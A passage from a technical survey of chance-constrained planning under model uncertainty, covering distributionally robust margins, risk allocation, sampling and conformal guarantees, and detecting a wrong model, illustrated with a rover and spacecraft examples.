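Renganathan, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, tested an optimised risk allocation with a wrong noise model. They simulated a vehicle steering down a narrowing corridor for 15 steps with a 10% risk budget. The planner assumed Gaussian errors, but the simulated errors were Laplace, and some of the 500 runs left the corridor. When the planner instead guarded against all distributions with the same mean and variance, it kept to the risk budget but was more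 cautious. They conclude that a Gaussian assumption can cause severe miscalculation of risk. The evidence is thin, because they don't give the failure rate, and a 10% budget would permit 50 failures in 500 runs.

A second simulation, of one spacecraft approaching another, compared three planners: robust margins with optimised shares, robust margins with equal shares, and Gaussian margins with optimised shares. The Gaussian plan stayed close to the edge of the permitted region, and the robust plan with equal shares stayed near the middle. The experiment shows the effect of the margins, but it doesn't show whether optimising the shares makes a wrong noise model more dangerous. Testing that would have required a fourth planner, with Gaussian margins and equal shares.

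A distribution with lighter tails can also change the outcome. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains one controller for a flight to Mars with Gaussian starting errors and another with uniform errors of the same mean and variance. Both controllers met every limit, but the average distance from the target on arrival was about 147,000 km with Gaussian errors and 298,000 km with uniform errors.

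### Planning against a set of distributions

A planner that doesn't trust a single distribution can use an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution it considers possible. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the limit to hold for all of them:

the highest probability of failure over all distributions in the set ≤ Δ

The usual set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case exactly. If the planned line is k standard deviations from the edge, the probability of going over is at most 1 / (1 + k²). To keep this at or below a share δ, the planner needs a margin of

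k = √((1 − δ) / δ)

standard deviations.

| Share of risk | Margin if Gaussian | Margin if Laplace | Margin if only the mean and variance are known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.77 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.39 | 31.6 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 7.65 | 316 |

With a standard deviation of 10 cm and a share of 0.1%, the rover has to stay 31 cm from the drop if its errors are Gaussian and 3.16 m if the planner knows only their mean and variance. Most of the difference comes from allowing for error distributions that no rover would have. For a 1% share, the worst case is a rover that swerves 99.5 cm towards the edge one time in a hundred and otherwise drives 1 cm further from it than planned. If the planner also knows that the distribution has a single peak, the margin for a 1% share falls from 9.95 to about 6.6 standard deviations. A planner that knows something about the tail should therefore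 use it to narrow the set of distributions it allows for, as Wolf and McMahon did when they admitted only distributions close to a Gaussian.

How the planner divides the budget matters much more under these margins. Raising a share from 0.5% to 1% lets the rover go 2.5 cm closer to the drop if its errors are Gaussian, and 42 cm closer if only their mean and variance are known. At the second place, where the rover stayed 40 cm away at a calculated risk of 0.003%, the worst-case risk is 5.9%, so the planner can no longer treat that place as nearly risk-free.

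*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) applies this to a planner that grows a tree of possible paths towards random points. In the tests, a robot moves among ten obstacles in a square 50 metres wide, with a 10% risk budget over 1,000 time steps. Dividing the budget equally allows a 0.001% risk for each obstacle at each step, which requires a margin of 316 standard deviations. The robot therefore has to stay about 3 metres from every obstacle, even though its position is uncertain by only about a centimetre.

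Their alternative reverses the order of the calculation:

1. Extend the tree by a stretch of path, without setting any shares.
2. At each step, work out the worst-case risk from each obstacle at that distance. This is the smallest share that permits the path.
3. Add up these shares and compare the total with the budget for the stretch, which is 0.1% for ten steps.
4. If the total fits, keep the path and carry any unused risk forward to the stretches that follow it.

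Ekenberg and colleagues prove that this method accepts every path that equal shares would accept. They then compare the average number of points the tree reached over 1,000 simulations.

| Division of the budget | Risk budget | Points in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 10% | 3,101 |
| Shares that fit the path | 10% | 8,175 |
| Shares that fit the path | 2% | 3,348 |

With shares that fit the path, the planner could cut the budget to a fifth and still explore slightly more than with equal shares. Ekenberg and colleagues measured exploration, not failures, so their evidence for safety comes from the proof rather than the experiment. The proof holds for any noise with the stated mean and variance, but it fails if the stated variance is too low.

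Boole's inequality is exact for the wind farms mentioned earlier, because *Distributionally Robust Frequency Constrained Scheduling for an Integrated Electricity-Gas System* fixes the mean and variance of each farm's output but assumes nothing about how the outputs depend on each other. The set of allowed distributions therefore includes some in which no two farms ever fall short together, and in those the chance that any farm falls short is the sum of the individual chances. The inequality can be too cautious for the sets in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, which contain every distribution close enough to the recorded data. Closeness depends on how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

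### Robust planning with a hidden state

A robust POMDP applies the same idea to an agent that can't see the state. Each probability in the model, such as the sensor's accuracy, can take any value in a set, and the planner chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the probability of loose ground is between 5% and 20%, and the sensor is right between 85% and 95% of the time. The rover's best plan is riskiest at 20% and 85%, where its risk of 1.29% is over budget, so a robust planner rejects it. The rover instead goes fast after a "firm" reading and stops after a "loose" one, which has a worst-case risk of 0.94%. If the original model was right, this caution lowers the expected value from 9.28 to 8.2. Guo and Wang's separate limit for every fault is stricter, because it must hold for any prior.

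The agent no longer has a single belief. After a "loose" reading, the probability of loose ground could be anything from 23% to 83%. This makes it harder to plan backwards from the end of the task. The simplest method takes the worst probabilities separately at each point in the plan, but these may contradict each other. For the rover's best plan, it assumes a sensor that is right 85% of the time in the "firm" branch and 95% of the time in the "loose" branch. The resulting risk is 1.32%, slightly more than any single sensor could cause. Such contradictions can add up over many steps, so the planner may become much more cautious than the set of models requires. Finding the worst single model instead requires the planner to compare whole policies.

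*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) applies the simpler method to an agent that can see the state but has to learn what its actions do. The algorithm draws n samples of what happens next for every action in every state. It then considers every distribution close enough to these samples in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and works backwards using the worst one at each step. It also subtracts a safety margin from the permitted probability of failure. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved" instead of a plan.

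The set can include outcomes that never appeared in the samples because of the direction in which the divergence is measured. For a single action that can only succeed or fail, the set would still include failure probabilities of up to 0.99% after 1,000 successes in a row, at 95% confidence. A 0.99% failure probability would use almost all of a 1% risk budget.

The result holds for every policy at once, including one that the planner chose after looking at the data, so it also guards against the optimiser's curse. However, it requires many samples. Halving the safety margin takes about four times as many, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid this. They also assume that the learner can try any action in any state any number of times. This is possible in a simulator, but a real rover can't tip over repeatedly to estimate how likely it is to tip.

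### Guarantees from samples

A planner can test each plan on random samples of what may happen instead of using distributions. If it simulates whole drives and counts each failed drive once, it doesn't need to divide the budget over time steps, and failures that occur together cause no error. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* also uses samples when the uncertainty isn't Gaussian, and applies conditional value at risk to each constraint.

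Sampling has its own form of the optimiser's curse. A plan with a true risk of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 simulations, so it often appears to meet a 1% limit. If the planner tests ten such plans on separate samples, at least one will almost certainly pass. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in motion planning for a robot arm. With too few samples, the optimiser moves towards plans that meet the limit in the samples but break it in reality. This is probably also why the particle method in Ono and Williams's underwater test, which used 20 samples, exceeded its 5% limit.

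Brudermüller and colleagues therefore allow fewer failures among the samples than the risk limit would suggest. For the rover, 1,000 simulations would have to contain at most four failures, not ten, to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. If there were no failures, 299 simulations would be enough.

These numbers assume that the planner chose the plan without looking at the samples. An optimiser uses the samples to choose the plan, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the plan it returns. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the padding still works well in simulations and on a real robot that reaches across a conveyor belt. The planner can restore the guarantee by testing the finished plan on fresh samples. If it wants to choose among ten finished plans, it can use Boole's inequality to divide the 5% chance of a wrong guarantee equally among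 them. Each plan then has to pass 528 simulations without a failure, compared with 299 for a single plan.

Scenario optimisation is an older method that requires a plan to succeed in every sample. Its theory specifies how many samples to use, but Brudermüller and colleagues point out that it mostly covers convex problems and specifies far more samples than tests suggest are needed.

All of these guarantees apply to the simulator. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a controller without random disturbances in flight, then adds stronger and stronger ones to measure what happens when the simulator is wrong. The spread of positions and speeds at arrival exceeded its limit first, while the spacecraft was still reaching Mars reliably. Like the table for the rover, this kind of test shows how much error a plan can tolerate,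 and the designer doesn't need to know the true disturbances to run it.

### Conformal prediction and equal shares

Conformal prediction obtains a guarantee from recorded errors. Suppose engineers have recorded the largest sideways error on each of 500 earlier drives. To get a margin that the next drive's largest error will exceed with probability at most α, they sort the recorded errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α) × 501, rounded up. For an α of 5%, this is the 476th smallest. The errors can have any distribution, but the drives must be exchangeable, so that the new drive is no more likely than any earlier one to have the largest error. New terrain or worn wheels would break this assumption.

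Small shares need a lot of data. For a share of 0.1%, the engineers need at least 999 recorded drives, because with fewer, no recorded error is large enough to serve as the margin. A planner that divides 1% equally among ten steps therefore needs 999 drives, while one that gives one step 0.55% and the others 0.05% each needs 1,999. This is a practical reason to use equal shares when data are scarce.

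*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a theoretical argument about chains of language-model steps that detect attacks on computer networks. The first step sorts traffic into five categories, and the second identifies which of four variants an attack is. Conformal prediction gives each step a set of possible answers, and the chain succeeds if the right answer is in the set at every step. If step k is allowed to fail with probability αₖ, Boole's inequality limits the chain's failure probability to the sum of the αₖ, however the designer divides that total among the steps.

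To tell the divisions apart, Li makes a stronger assumption, that each limit holds even given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then at least

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_K)

For a fixed total, this product is largest when all the shares are equal, but the advantage is tiny. With a total of 10% over two steps, equal shares guarantee 90.25%, and shares of 7% and 3% guarantee 90.21%. Li also points out that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide the stronger guarantee, and that unequal shares could perform better in practice if one step is much harder than another.

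In tests with six language models and two sets of network data, equal shares did slightly better or just as well.

| Total failure allowance | Chain success, equal shares | 70% of allowance to step 1 | 70% of allowance to step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

Every division stayed below its risk limit, so the table mainly shows how much of the allowance each one left unused. Unequal shares are usually meant to gain something else for the same risk, such as fewer cases for a human analyst to check, but Li didn't measure any such gain. The result is therefore compatible with the gains from unequal shares in control and scheduling.

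The guarantee is also an average over the calibration data a designer might have collected, so a particular chain can do worse. With a 90% target, one of Li's twelve combinations of model and data succeeded 89.4% of the time. A designer can check a particular chain on new labelled cases, but this also needs a large sample. With about 400 test cases for one dataset and 110 for the other, the average upper bound on the failure probability was 12.4%, worse than the 10% from Boole's inequality. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the average bound fell to 8.6%.

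### Dangers missing from the model

None of these methods protects an agent from a contingency that its model leaves out. Suppose 1% of slopes are hollow rather than firm or loose. A hollow slope always produces the reading "firm", and the rover falls through the surface 50% of the time if it crosses fast and 5% of the time if it crosses slowly. The true risk of the rover's best plan is then 1.29%, while always crossing slowly has a risk of 0.34%.

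The rover can't discover this from its readings. Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability of each state by how likely the observation is in that state, so a state with a probability of zero stays at zero. A wide ambiguity set doesn't help if all its distributions cover the same two kinds of ground. Lu and Yi's sets allow for outcomes that haven't yet occurred, but only if they are already on the list of possible outcomes.

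The simplest protection is a reserve like the one mission managers hold. Because the rover has only a few plans, the value falls in steps as the reserve grows. A reserve of up to 0.206 percentage points doesn't lower the value, because the best plan without a coin leaves that much of the risk budget unused. A larger reserve lowers the value to 8.2, and one above 0.395 points lowers it to 6.

The right size for a reserve is hard to determine. If earlier rovers have crossed 299 slopes and all of them were firm or loose, engineers can be 95% confident that other kinds of ground make up at most 1% of similar slopes. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require 2,995 such slopes. Few missions have such records, so engineers usually set the reserve by judgement, which is open to the same objection as the multiplied contamination factors in planetary protection.

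A reserve also treats all plans alike, although hollow ground adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of the best plan and only 0.05 to that of always crossing slowly. The designer can represent this difference by adding a third contingency, "something else", with a small probability and pessimistic failure rates for each action. This favors actions that work on many kinds of ground, like the safety cable in the earlier example. The failure rates are guesses, but the designer can vary them to see how the chosen plan changes. With the figures above, the rover's best plan stays within its budget if hollow ground makes up at most 0.4% of slopes.

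### Detecting a wrong model during the task

An agent can also check its model against what it observes. A rover that can fail only once can't do this by counting failures, so it has to use something that happens more often.

Position errors work well for testing the model. If the rover's sideways errors are Gaussian, about 1.3 of every 1,000 independent measurements will be more than three standard deviations towards the drop. If they are Laplace, about seven will be. An alarm that goes off at five or more such errors in 1,000 measurements would be false about 1% of the time and would detect the Laplace distribution 84% of the time. The rover could run this test without leaving its route.

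A wrong prior is much harder to detect. The rover's model predicts a "loose" reading on 18% of slopes, but if loose ground is twice as common as assumed, the rate is 26%. Even after 100 slopes, an alarm with a false-positive rate of about 5% would detect this difference only 63% of the time. A failing sensor can make the readings look reassuring. If it misses half the loose slopes, "loose" readings fall from 18% to 14%, while the risk of the rover's best plan nearly doubles.

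The output of conformal prediction sometimes shows that the data have changed. Li calibrated the first step of the chain on one set of network data and applied it to the other. The prediction set then missed the right answer in every case, for all six models and in both directions, even when the model's most likely answer was right 78% of the time. Almost all of these sets were empty, because no answer was convincing enough to meet the threshold set by the calibration data. On familiar data, only about 4% were empty. A system could therefore detect the change within a few cases, without knowing any right answers. A smaller change might be harder to detect.

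After an alarm, the agent needs a safe response, such as stopping or switching to a plan with more tolerance, like always crossing slowly. It is riskier to adjust a risk threshold until the agent can continue, as ConstrainedZero does during its search, because the agent may relax its limit just when its model has become unreliable.

The agent also has to correct its record of the risk it has already taken. On the 100-leg drive, a rover that has taken four shortcuts has recorded 0.5 percentage points of risk, half of its 1% budget. If it then finds that shortcuts are twice as dangerous as it thought, those four have used the whole budget, and it has to take detours for the rest of the drive.
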